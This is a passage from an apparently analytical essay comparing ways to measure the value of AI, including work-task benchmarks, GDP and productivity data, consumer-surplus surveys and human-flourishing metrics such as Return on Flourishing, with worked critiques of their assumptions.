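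Ranking the models by the dollar value of the projects they completed can also change their order. In the original results, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok but earned more, at $1,180. Manus completed 2.5% of projects, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2% of the value.

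Mazeika and colleagues also use a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if the client uses AI wherever it does the job acceptably for less. Suppose the model in the example costs $50 per attempt. The 40 completed projects then cost $2,000 instead of $9,600, so the total falls by 7.6%. This assumes that the client knows in advance which projects the model can do. A client who had to try it on all 100 would spend another $3,000 on failures, which would reduce the saving to 4.6%, not counting the cost of checking the results.

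An investor or a finance minister should care more about the value figure. The count may matter more to freelancers, because 38 of the 60 small jobs have gone and beginners often depend on them.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, proposed a test without graders, in which an AI is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The AI would have to find something people want, get a manufacturer to produce it, and market and sell it. A human would step in only where the law or a bank required one.

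Suleyman's proposal combines a capability measure with a commercial one. It addresses a weakness of the other tests, because the AI passes only if strangers spend their own money. The AI also has to work out what to do, whereas GDPval gives it complete instructions.

A single run of a test that asks an AI to make a million dollars would prove little, because one lucky product could make the money and a very able system could fail if a competitor launched the same week. Hardly any people could pass, so it is also a poor test of whether AI has matched them. Repeating it at scale would be hard, because a thousand copies of the same system starting shops in the same month would compete for customers, and most would probably miss the target however capable they were. The test also ignores whether the products are useful, so an AI that sold a million dollars' worth of useless diet pills would pass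 as easily as one that sold good bicycle lamps.

### What a high score leaves out

None of these tests counts unpaid work. A woman who looks after her father after his stroke earns no wage and adds nothing to GDP, so a method that starts from GDP and wages cannot select what she does. GDPval includes hospital nursing, but only the tasks that fit in a file, such as writing a care plan, and not turning the patient or noticing that he has stopped eating.

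Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against basing a benchmark on shares of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can use AI very profitably. Their test covers fields such as chip design, trading and biology, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12%. This selection is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models or guessing where the revenue will come from. But omitting government makes the test a worse measure of benefit, since much government work is for people who could not pay for it themselves.

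Tests built from paid work also leave out worthwhile work that nobody funds. Clients once paid for most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, but a tenant facing eviction who can't afford a lawyer never posts a job. This omission matters more for judging a model's benefit than its ability. A model that drafts a good brief for a bank can presumably draft one for the tenant, but its score doesn't show whether it has done so.

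The tests also don't count harm from work done well. The catastrophic failures that Patwardhan and colleagues looked for were errors, such as insulting a customer or suggesting something dangerous. GDPval's occupations include sales agents for financial products, and a grader who compares two brochures for a bad investment may well prefer the more persuasive one. The Remote Labor Index has evaluators judge work as a "reasonable client" would, so they don't represent anyone the client's project might hurt.

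Finally, graders do not pay for the work they judge. The dollar values in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come from human wages or fees, which would fall if AI could do the work cheaply. Once anyone can get an acceptable logo for $5, few clients will pay $200 for one. A model that completes projects worth $9,600 at human prices might bring its developer only a few hundred dollars in revenue. Clients would keep most of the difference, and freelancers would lose the fees.

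### Higher scores and flat profits

The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit has not risen along with test scores, although one would expect it to if AI can do so much paid work. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, found that this share was flat at 37%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% between October 2025 and July 2026.

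The contrast is weaker evidence against the tests than it looks. The survey came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't reflect what those models do for a business. It also counts companies rather than measuring how much they gain, so a firm whose gain from AI grew from $10,000 to $10 million would be part of the 37% both times. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests that firms already buying AI now use it much more.

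Profit can also stay flat when AI works well. If every accounting firm uses AI to cut its costs by a fifth, competition may force them all to lower their fees. The benefit would then go to their clients and would not show up in a survey of the firms' operating profit.

Still, some of the gap is probably real. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms first had to change their procedures and habits. Another reason is that most of GPT-5's 474-fold cost advantage in their figures disappeared once an expert had to check and redo its work. Few jobs, moreover, consist of separate tasks with complete instructions. If an employee finishes a report in one hour instead of seven, profits do not rise unless the firm has useful work for her to do in the six hours saved.

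OpenAI's December study is a more direct attempt to connect scores with what businesses do. According to Newsroom America, weekly requests per active business user grew 3.5-fold for OpenAI's most advanced models and 1.4-fold overall between April and November. The economists also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. Use of advanced models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, with a correlation of 0.34.

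The correlation is modest. Squaring it gives about 0.12, so differences in GDPval gains would account for roughly 12% of the variation in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The economists say that benchmarks do not fully account for what drives use. Even a much stronger correlation would have linked scores to use, not profit, because a sales team can triple its requests to a model without making another sale.

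## The case for measuring value to users and the economy

When competition passes the gains from AI on to customers, those gains don't appear in the accounts of the company that made the AI. Some economists, and at least one chief executive, would therefore measure, still in money, what everyone else gains. They do this mainly by looking at the growth of the whole economy or by finding out how much people would have to be paid to give up AI.

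### Nadella's 10% test

In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive what would happen if the company's AI revenue kept growing at its current pace. Nadella replied that the first thing to look at was GDP. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." Patel calculated that this would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. Nadella expected most of the gains to go to the industries that use AI, not to technology companies. He repeated the argument to investors a month later, according to Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet*.

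The test has two advantages. A lab can tune a model to do well on a benchmark, but it can't make the world economy double every seven years that way. Statisticians also adjust GDP for price changes, so if AI makes legal advice cheaper and people buy more of it, the extra advice counts as growth even if lawyers earn no more than before. Nadella had a commercial reason to like a demanding test, because Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, but that doesn't make the test a bad one.

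US economic growth has not come close to 10%. In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. This was nearly double the second quarter's 2.2%, as Brown (2026) noted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and above the average of 3.1% since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). In the same answer, Nadella also mentioned 7%, and 5% for developed countries after inflation. The US came fairly near 5%, but only for one quarter. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if a quarter's pace lasted all year. Over the whole year to September 2026, the economy grew by a little more than 2%, partly because it had hardly grown in the last quarter of 2025.

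AI could add a percentage point to world growth, worth another $1 trillion of output each year, and still fall far short of Nadella's benchmark. A better measure is how many points of growth AI has added, but this requires separating AI's effect from everything else that moves GDP, including interest rates, fuel prices and government spending. Spending on building AI is the hardest to separate.

### Data centres count as output

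GDP is the value of what a country produces in a period. Statisticians usually calculate it from spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

Here C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government spending, X is exports and M is imports. The formula subtracts imports because the other terms include spending on foreign goods, which the country didn't produce.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion building a data centre in Texas, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so US GDP rises by $4 billion. The construction adds this $4 billion to GDP even if nobody ever uses the computers or benefits from them.

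AI can appear to boost the economy before it has made anyone more productive. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) describes AI as already affecting GDP through its investment boom, while economists still debate how it will affect productivity. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports a first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on housing fell at a rate of 3.3%, partly because data centres were taking resources from home building.

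How much AI spending adds to US growth depends mostly on imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes estimates by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board. In the last quarter of 2025, AI spending contributed about 0.75 percentage points to growth, but imported equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the next quarter, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of all US growth. It rose because companies imported less hardware relative to what they spent, not because the spending had become five times as useful.

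The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of AI-related goods subtracted. His breakdown leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, so AI spending may still have added to growth, but it can't account for most of the 4.3% increase in GDP.

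Estimates of AI investment's contribution to US growth differ greatly depending on whether they subtract imports. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports a calculation by Jason Furman of Harvard, which doesn't subtract them, that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment over the whole year at "basically zero". *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains how both impressions could arise. The spending boom gave US demand an exceptional boost, but much of the money went to foreign factories that make chips and assemble servers.

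Nadella's test is about the world economy, where subtracting imports doesn't help because a chip imported into Texas counts as output in Taiwan. The full $10 billion therefore appears in world GDP. Patel suggested in the interview that a company that believed in 10% growth should be spending $800 billion instead of the $80 billion Microsoft had planned. If Microsoft had done that without drawing workers and materials away from other projects, the extra $720 billion would have added about 0.7% to world output before any customers used what it built. Spending the same amount the next year would have added nothing more to growth. Construction couldn't plausibly keep the world growing at 10%, so Nadella's threshold is fairly safe from this error, but the smaller changes in growth that people actually argue about are not.

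The benefits of AI should eventually appear in GDP in other ways. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the services sold from new data centres could soon add about as much to US GDP as building them has. Sales of these services are better evidence of benefit than construction, because customers wanted the services enough to buy them. When the buyer is a business, however, its payment is a cost of producing something else. A bank that spends $1 million on Claude raises GDP only if it produces more, or better, services for its own customers.

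### Output per hour

Output per hour of work is a more direct measure of whether AI makes people more productive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compared the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, revised the increase to 2.4%.

US labour productivity has grown by a respectable but ordinary 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle and 2.2% a year since 1947. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't fully explain the faster growth. Productivity grew much faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020. But one quarter is weak evidence, especially because data-centre construction also raises output per hour if it employs few workers relative to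 its value.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* tracks 12 data series that might give early warning of explosive growth. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Defenders of AI's economic value have two replies. One is that firms adopt new technology slowly, so productivity may rise quickly after a delay. The other is that GDP leaves out some of AI's value even in the long run. Suppose a man used to pay $200 for help with his tax return and now gets equally good help from a free chatbot. He is $200 better off, but GDP no longer includes the $200 fee. If he spends the money on something else, GDP recovers, but it still doesn't include the value of the free advice. This example doesn't count the tax preparer's loss. Most people who use AI pay nothing for it, so the value left out of GDP could be large.

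### A month without AI

Economists at Stanford and elsewhere have tried to fill the gap with a measure called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). It is based on consumer surplus, which is what a good is worth to its users beyond what they pay. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to chatbots.

In a March 2026 survey, 1,908 US adults who had used generative AI at least once or twice said whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month starting the next morning in exchange for a sum of money. Each person was offered one sum, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. A similar survey in July 2025 covered 1,491 people.

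The researchers wanted to find people's willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which someone would give up a thing they already have. Few people could name that sum accurately, but most can say whether they would accept $50. A refusal shows only that the person's WTA is above $50. With enough people answering at each price, the researchers can work out how WTA varies across the group.

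WTA also accounts for what people already pay. A subscriber who gets $50 of value a month from a $20 plan should accept $30, her consumer surplus, to go without it, because she also saves the $20. This may be why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that paying for a subscription raised the median valuation by only $2.90 after they accounted for how much people used the tools. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 higher than that of infrequent users.

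One drawback of measuring value by willingness to accept (WTA) is that people usually demand more to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Their income limits what they can pay, but nothing limits what they can ask for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think WTA is the right measure for something people already have, which is reasonable, but it tends to produce larger estimates of surplus than willingness to pay does.

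### From yes and no to $172 billion

The next step was to fit a curve to the answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a logit model, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no choice to a number. The probability that someone accepts an offer of *p* dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

The researchers choose α and β to match the answers as closely as possible. The slope, β, determines how fast acceptance rises as the offer goes up. If *m* is the median WTA, the offer that exactly half of users would accept, the same equation gives a simple formula for the share who refuse:

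Pr(refuse) = 1 / (1 + (*p*/*m*)^β)

The median willingness to accept (WTA) was $11.48 a month. The mean was $124.50, which the researchers calculated by adding up the share of users who refuse at every price from $0 to $500, the area under the curve. Someone whose WTA is $80 refuses every offer below $80 and so contributes $80 to the total, while someone who would want $2,000 contributes only $500 because the sum stops there.

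To turn this into a national total, they multiplied it by the number of users and by twelve months. An outside survey had found that 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, or 115.33 million people:

115.33 million × $124.50 × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

With the median in place of the mean, the result is less than a tenth as large:

115.33 million × $11.48 × 12 = $15.9 billion a year

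Only the first figure estimates the total gain, because a total is the mean times the number of people. The second is what the total would be if every user valued AI as much as the median user does. The difference between them shows how unequal the valuations are. Half of American users would give up every chatbot for a month for about the price of lunch, while a minority would want hundreds of dollars. The mean is the right figure for a company that wants to add as much value as possible, but the median deserves at least as much attention if the company's mission is to benefit everybody, as OpenAI's is.

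The comparison with revenue also depends on whether the surplus is calculated from the mean or the median. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI at about $14.2 billion in 2025 and treat that as an upper limit for US revenue. The $172 billion surplus, which uses the mean, is about twelve times as large, while the surplus based on the median is only slightly higher than the revenue.

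### The $500 cap

The mean is much higher than the median because of people with very high valuations, and the survey contains little information about them. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the least they would have accepted could have been $501 or $5,000. The researchers counted them all at $500, which they described as conservative.

The cap is conservative in one sense, but it makes the total depend heavily on a number that the researchers chose. Their appendix lists the average effect of price on acceptance instead of the slope itself. Doubling the offer persuaded only about six more people in a hundred to accept. The published median and mean together imply a slope of about 0.41, which is low enough to fit the six-point effect well. With that slope, we can work out what the mean would have been under a different cap.

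| Highest WTA counted | Mean WTA per month | US total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | about $38 | about $53 billion |
| $500 (as published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $201 | about $280 billion |
| No limit | infinite | infinite |

The last row follows from the slope being less than 1. At high prices, doubling the offer reduces the share of people who refuse by only about a quarter. But the range from $1,000 to $2,000 is twice as wide as the range from $500 to $1,000, so it adds more to the mean. The range from $2,000 to $4,000 adds more again, and the sum grows without limit. If the slope were above 1, refusals would fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

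Without a cap, the estimated value of chatbots to Americans is infinite, which can't be right. It comes from extending a curve far beyond the prices that anyone saw. The data alone therefore can't settle the total, and about 70% of the published $172 billion is value above the first $100 a month.

The curve may also overestimate how many users have high valuations below the cap. With a slope of 0.41, it predicts that nearly 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did. Cutting off high valuations may make the published mean too low, while this overestimate may make it too high. The median has neither problem, since it lies between the $10 and $20 offers and hardly depends on responses to the $500 offer.

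### Growth since 2025

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the annual surplus rose from $116.2 billion in July 2025 to $172.3 billion in March 2026. Over the same period, the mean monthly surplus per user rose from $98 to $124.50, and the number of users grew from 98.78 million to 115.33 million.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the estimate over time, shows how to divide an increase like this. Multiplying the original number of users by the rise in mean valuation gives $31.4 billion, and multiplying the number of new users by the original mean gives $19.5 billion. The remaining $5.3 billion or so comes from new users also having the higher valuation. By these figures, a little over half of the growth came from people valuing AI more.

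The change in the typical user's valuation is harder to pin down because the paper gives two medians for 2025: $3.39 in the table, close to the $3.40 in the abstract, and $2.27 in two places in the text. The median therefore rose either more than threefold or fivefold in eight months, far more than the 27% rise in the mean. A smaller survey in December 2024 had found a median of $0.52. Even so, Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes two of the same economists estimating the 2024 surplus at $97 billion. The measured surplus from a technology can evidently be enormous even when half of its users would give it up for a month for about 50 cents or less.

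By July 2026 the estimate had reached $183 billion. This time the increase came from more people using AI, while the average value per user fell slightly even though the models had improved. New users may explain the fall, because people who take up a tool late often need it less and can lower the average even if existing users value it as much as before or more. The fall could also be due to chance, since each survey sampled different people.

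These totals don't measure the value of any one company's products, because respondents had to imagine losing every AI tool at once. Someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and might want very little compensation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. After adjusting for other factors, they also found that people who used several tools didn't value them significantly more. They interpret the second result as a possible sign that the tools are close substitutes. If so, the industry could be worth $183 billion a year to American users, yet they would lose only a small part of that value if any one company disappeared. To measure the value of one AGI project, a survey would have to offer people money to give up only that project's products.

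### The share that innovators keep

The best historical evidence that profit understates benefit comes from a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated how much of the gain from new technology went to innovators as extra profit and how much went to everyone else, largely through lower prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite his finding that innovators kept about 3% of what society gained from the big new technologies of roughly 1950 to 2000.

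At that rate, each dollar of profit for an innovator comes with about $32 of gains for other people. The $100 billion of profit in OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft would correspond to more than $3 trillion of total benefit, and measuring an AGI project by its profit alone would leave out nearly all of that benefit.

This is a strong argument against reading a small profit as a small benefit, and it is more favorable to AI companies than most criticisms of the commercial test. But we can't calculate a company's benefit by multiplying its profit by 33, because the 3% is an average over decades and many technologies. Two AI companies with the same profit could have done very different amounts of good, since a company with a secure monopoly keeps more of the value it creates, and one whose product is easy to copy may keep none.

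Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider their results consistent with Nordhaus's pattern. On their main estimate, consumer revenue is about 8% of the combined value to users and sellers. But some of that revenue covers costs, so the innovators' share may be much smaller. If the estimate used the median instead of the mean, revenue would be nearly half of the combined value, so the resemblance to Nordhaus's figure also depends on the minority of users with very high valuations.

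### Hypothetical answers and missing costs

These surveys didn't actually pay anyone to give up AI for a month, and respondents typically spent about three minutes on the whole questionnaire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer a hypothetical question differently from a real one. They argue that any such bias is probably similar in each survey, so changes over time are more reliable than the totals. That is plausible, but the bias could easily shift as people become more familiar with AI and better able to imagine a month without it. The researchers list checks against real behaviour among their next steps. A study that paid people to stop using AI would be far more convincing, even with a few hundred participants.

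Some of the errors probably make the estimate too low. People can put off a task for a month but not for a year, so losing AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as losing it for a month. They may also overlook the AI in search engines and customer service. The surplus excludes the profits of AI companies and of the businesses that use their models. But nearly half of the respondents use AI for work. If it helps them produce more, GDP may already include some of the value they report, and adding the surplus to GDP would count that part twice.

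The largest omission is the effect on other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that theirs is not a full analysis of welfare and that they haven't measured effects such as "digital addiction", changes in people's expertise and the pace of scientific discovery. A high WTA doesn't always indicate a benefit, even to the person who states it. A student may want $200 to give up her chatbot only because her classmates would keep theirs, and a lonely man may put a high price on one that tells him he is always right.

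The surveys also count a dollar the same whoever gains it, although $100 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. The researchers excluded anyone who had never used AI, so the $183 billion would not reflect the losses of an illustrator who has never used AI but has lost half her clients to it.

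## The case for measuring human flourishing

Some researchers would judge an AI project by whether people's lives improve. They regard output, income and even satisfied wants as means to a good life. They reject the assumption that what people value is good for them, which economists make when they ask how much money people would want in return for giving up AI.

### Output and wants as means

The best-known version of this argument comes from the economist Amartya Sen. His capability approach, which he developed over two decades and drew together in *Development as Freedom* (1999), assesses what people are able to do and be, including whether they can eat well, read, or take part in public life. Income helps, but people differ in what they can do with it. A woman who uses a wheelchair may need far more money than her neighbour to get to the same job. Sen cared about freedom as well as outcomes,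 so he distinguished a person who fasts from one who starves, even if both eat equally little, because the person fasting could choose to eat.

By this standard, even an excellent free AI tutor is worth nothing to a child with no internet connection and very little to one who has to work all afternoon.

Sen distrusted satisfied wants as a guide to well-being because people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want little. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that AI makes wants an even worse guide, because a system can help create the wants it satisfies. If a chatbot learns which moods keep a user talking, it can make her use it more and be willing to pay more for it without doing her any good.

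In 2008 the French government asked Sen, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report noted that traffic jams can raise GDP because drivers burn more petrol. The commission recommended that governments shift emphasis from measuring production to measuring wellbeing, including health, education, social connections and the environment. It did not settle on a single index to replace GDP.

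The principle that AI projects should be judged by their effect on human flourishing is hard to disagree with, since nobody wants GDP for its own sake. It is much less certain that anyone can measure flourishing well enough to do this.

### Six domains and twelve questions

The most widely used measure in this debate comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. In 2017 he defined flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", and he later added that this includes the person's surroundings. According to *Vitality Revisited*, a review of the concept, he thought earlier measures had left out health, financial stability and virtue.

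VanderWeele looked for things that nearly everyone wants, and wants for their own sake. He chose five: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. He added a sixth, financial and material stability, because people need it to keep the other five.

His survey has two questions for each domain, as *Thriving from work questionnaire* describes. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10, for example by rating how strongly they agree with "I understand my purpose in life". The overall score is the sum of all 12 answers, up to 120.

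The total can hide very low scores in one area. Suppose a man gives himself 9 on ten of the questions but 1 on both questions about relationships. He scores 92, the same as a neighbour who answers 8 to the same ten questions and 6 to the two on relationships, although only the first man is very lonely.

The domains do seem to be separate. *Psychometric Properties of Flourishing Scales From a Comprehensive Well-Being Assessment* tested a related survey and found that the answers fitted a model with six distinct domains and stayed fairly stable when people took the survey again. The Global Flourishing Study has collected three waves of data on flourishing from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory, according to Gallup's *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (2026).

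Surveys of human flourishing count a cleaner's answers as much as a surgeon's and include people who have never used AI, unlike surveys that ask people to put a price on AI. But people are not always good judges of themselves, particularly of their character, which even a bully may rate highly.

### Return on Flourishing

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, the fullest proposal for applying this idea to AI, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) argue that flourishing should be a primary criterion of success for AI, including the race to build AGI. They would count it as a failure of the technology, not just of politics, if societies invested trillions of dollars in AI without much improving people's lives.

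The Flourishing Metrics cover six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Spiritual wellbeing includes meaning and hope, with or without religion. VanderWeele's domain of character is no longer a separate dimension, although moral agency is one of the indicators of spiritual wellbeing. The metrics also add planetary wellbeing, the health of the ecosystems that people depend on.

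Ruan and colleagues also want to supplement surveys with records such as sickness absence, debt, volunteering and air quality, because they consider surveys too slow and costly for companies that are adopting AI quickly. They warn that some of these records are ambiguous. For example, more visits to a workplace counsellor could mean that staff are more distressed, or that they find it easier to get help.

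To combine the measurements, they first define the flourishing of one person, *F*ᵢ, as some function of that person's six dimensions. They then add up everyone's flourishing, giving each person a weight:

*F* = Σ ωᵢ*F*ᵢ

They also write what they call an expanded form, in which the weights add up to 1:

*F* = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The letters stand for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, in that order. Return on Flourishing (RoF) is the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent to bring it about:

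RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

Suppose a group of clinics spends $400,000 on an AI system that writes notes and plans shifts for 200 nurses. The table shows invented average scores, out of 10, before and after.

| Dimension | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 6.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 |
| Emotional | 5.8 | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| Financial | 6.2 | 7.4 | +1.2 |
| Relational | 7.0 | 5.8 | −1.2 |
| Spiritual | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
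| Planetary | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

If all six dimensions have equal weight, average flourishing rises by 0.2 points per nurse, or 40 points for all 200. Dividing 40 by $400,000 gives an RoF of one point for every $10,000.

As with financial return on investment, a high ratio doesn't mean a large benefit. If the clinics could gain 20 points by spending $100,000 on longer breaks, the RoF would be twice as high but the nurses would gain only half as much. RoF is therefore more useful for deciding how to spend a limited budget than for judging how much good an AGI project has done.

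Finally, Ruan and colleagues propose that AI systems should aim for flourishing as well as profit. They write the combined objective as

*R* = αΠ + β*F*

where Π is profit or another conventional target, such as engagement or output, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant.

### Where the formulas go wrong

The nurses gained on average, but their working relationships got much worse. Perhaps they earned more and slept better, while the software broke up teams that used to plan their shifts together. In a weighted sum, the financial gain can cancel this loss, but Ruan and colleagues say gains in one dimension should not conceal serious harm in another.

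The result also depends on weights that nobody has calibrated, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge, so an employer who can choose the weights can often choose the result. If the clinics moved half of the weight on financial wellbeing to relationships, the overall gain would fall from 0.2 points to zero. If they moved all of it, the gain would become a loss of 0.2 points.

The notation confuses two kinds of weight. In the first equation for *F*, ω is the weight of a person, and in the second it is the weight of a dimension. Whether a low-paid nurse should count for more than a senior manager is a question about fairness between people. Whether friendship should count for more than income is a question about what makes a life good. This is easy to fix by using one set of weights, *a*, for people and another, *w*, for dimensions:

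*F* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s score on dimension *j*. Writing it this way at least makes clear that somebody has to make both decisions.

Ruan and colleagues also say that RoF should compare an intervention with what would have happened without it, but their longer version of the formula subtracts flourishing before the intervention from flourishing after it. If nurses at similar clinics without the software had also gained 0.1 points, the software's true effect and the RoF would both be half as large.

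A more basic problem with the combined objective is that it adds profit in dollars to flourishing in points. Suppose profit is $2 million, flourishing is 6 out of 10, and α and β are both 0.5. Then *R* is 1,000,003, almost all of it from profit. If the company's accountants record the same profit in billions, *R* becomes 3.001, and profit hardly matters. Raising β to 0.99 and cutting α to 0.01 wouldn't help in the first case, since profit would still contribute 20,000 and flourishing about 6.

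Dollars and points of flourishing can be added only if someone decides how many dollars a point is worth. The British Treasury made a similar decision in its 2021 wellbeing guidance, which values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year at about £13,000. Ruan and colleagues discuss this approach, called the WELLBY, but object that a single life-satisfaction score makes it hard to see harm in particular dimensions. Pricing each of their six dimensions separately would solve this problem, but it would also value lives in money, which their proposal was meant to avoid.

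### Safeguards and an imaginary pilot

Later in the paper, Ruan and colleagues add rules that go a long way towards preventing hidden losses. They would normally expand an AI project only if it met five conditions:

- its RoF is positive compared with what would otherwise have happened
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance
- no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss
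- the result holds up under other weights, measures and time periods
- no feasible alternative design does better.

The nurses' software would fail the fourth condition, because a modest change in the weights removes the gain. It might pass the second, since a fall from 7.0 to 5.8 is acceptable if the threshold is 5. The clinics couldn't then use RoF to decide whether the loss was "unacceptable" under the third condition. The thresholds and the people who set them would often matter more than the ratio.

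The five conditions do not fix the combined objective. A system that maximises *R* has no thresholds and will trade relationships for profit whenever the weights make that trade increase *R*. Ruan and colleagues sensibly say that RoF should be a decision aid and is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward, but this fits poorly with their proposal to put flourishing directly into AI objectives. If managers instead look at profit and flourishing side by side, as the rules for approving projects suggest, they don't need a common unit or the formula for *R*.

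Ruan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company that introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Some departments start later, so the company can compare them with the early ones. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This might count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under RoF the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay, and then measure again.

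The staggered start is a good design that a company could carry out. But the figures are imaginary, and Ruan and colleagues have not yet tested the framework in a field trial. It is also unclear why a company would delay a profitable system because of its staff's scores unless a regulator, a union or its own board required it to.

### Flourishing Value Theory

Ruan's companion paper sets out Flourishing Value Theory, the theory behind the ratio. It defines value as the lasting difference something makes to people's and communities' capabilities to flourish, taking into account who benefits and staying within social and planetary limits. Price, profit and GDP remain useful as partial signals.

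The theory distinguishes creating value from capturing it. A company that publishes a scientific discovery may create enormous value and earn almost nothing. Another may earn a great deal by drawing people's attention away from their families, which Ruan would count partly as a transfer rather than new value.

Ruan illustrates the theory with two firms that use identical AI systems to halve the hours of human work per unit of output. One quickly lays people off, watches the remaining staff more closely and passes the gains mainly to shareholders. The other introduces the system in stages, shares the profits and shortens the working week. Conventional productivity measures would rank the firms about equally, but Ruan would rank the second higher.

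The example is a strong reason not to judge a model's social value from the model alone. It also shows why the company that built the model is hard to judge. If both firms bought their system from OpenAI, most of the difference between them would be due to their own decisions, and it is not obvious how much credit or blame OpenAI should get.

Ruan deliberately uses no equations. Her main output is a profile that shows results separately for each group and dimension, and any overall score is secondary. She also proposes minimum levels for basic wellbeing, people's control over their own lives, the treatment of minorities and the environment. Gains elsewhere cannot make up for pushing someone below a minimum. She warns against using the theory as a single reward for an AI model.

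Floors avoid the arithmetic problems in the earlier proposal, but they are hard to apply to environmental damage. Ruan cites evidence that humanity has already crossed several planetary boundaries. If every project that adds to the damage fails the test, the rule would forbid almost any new data centre, including one that helped doctors save thousands of lives. If small amounts of extra damage are acceptable, someone again has to decide how much damage a project's benefits can justify.

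### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

RoF needs data on people's lives, which takes time to collect. Testing what AI models tell people is quicker. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on VanderWeele's six domains and a seventh, faith and spirituality. The benchmark comes from Gloo, a company that provides technology to churches, ministries and nonprofits (Gloo, *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*).

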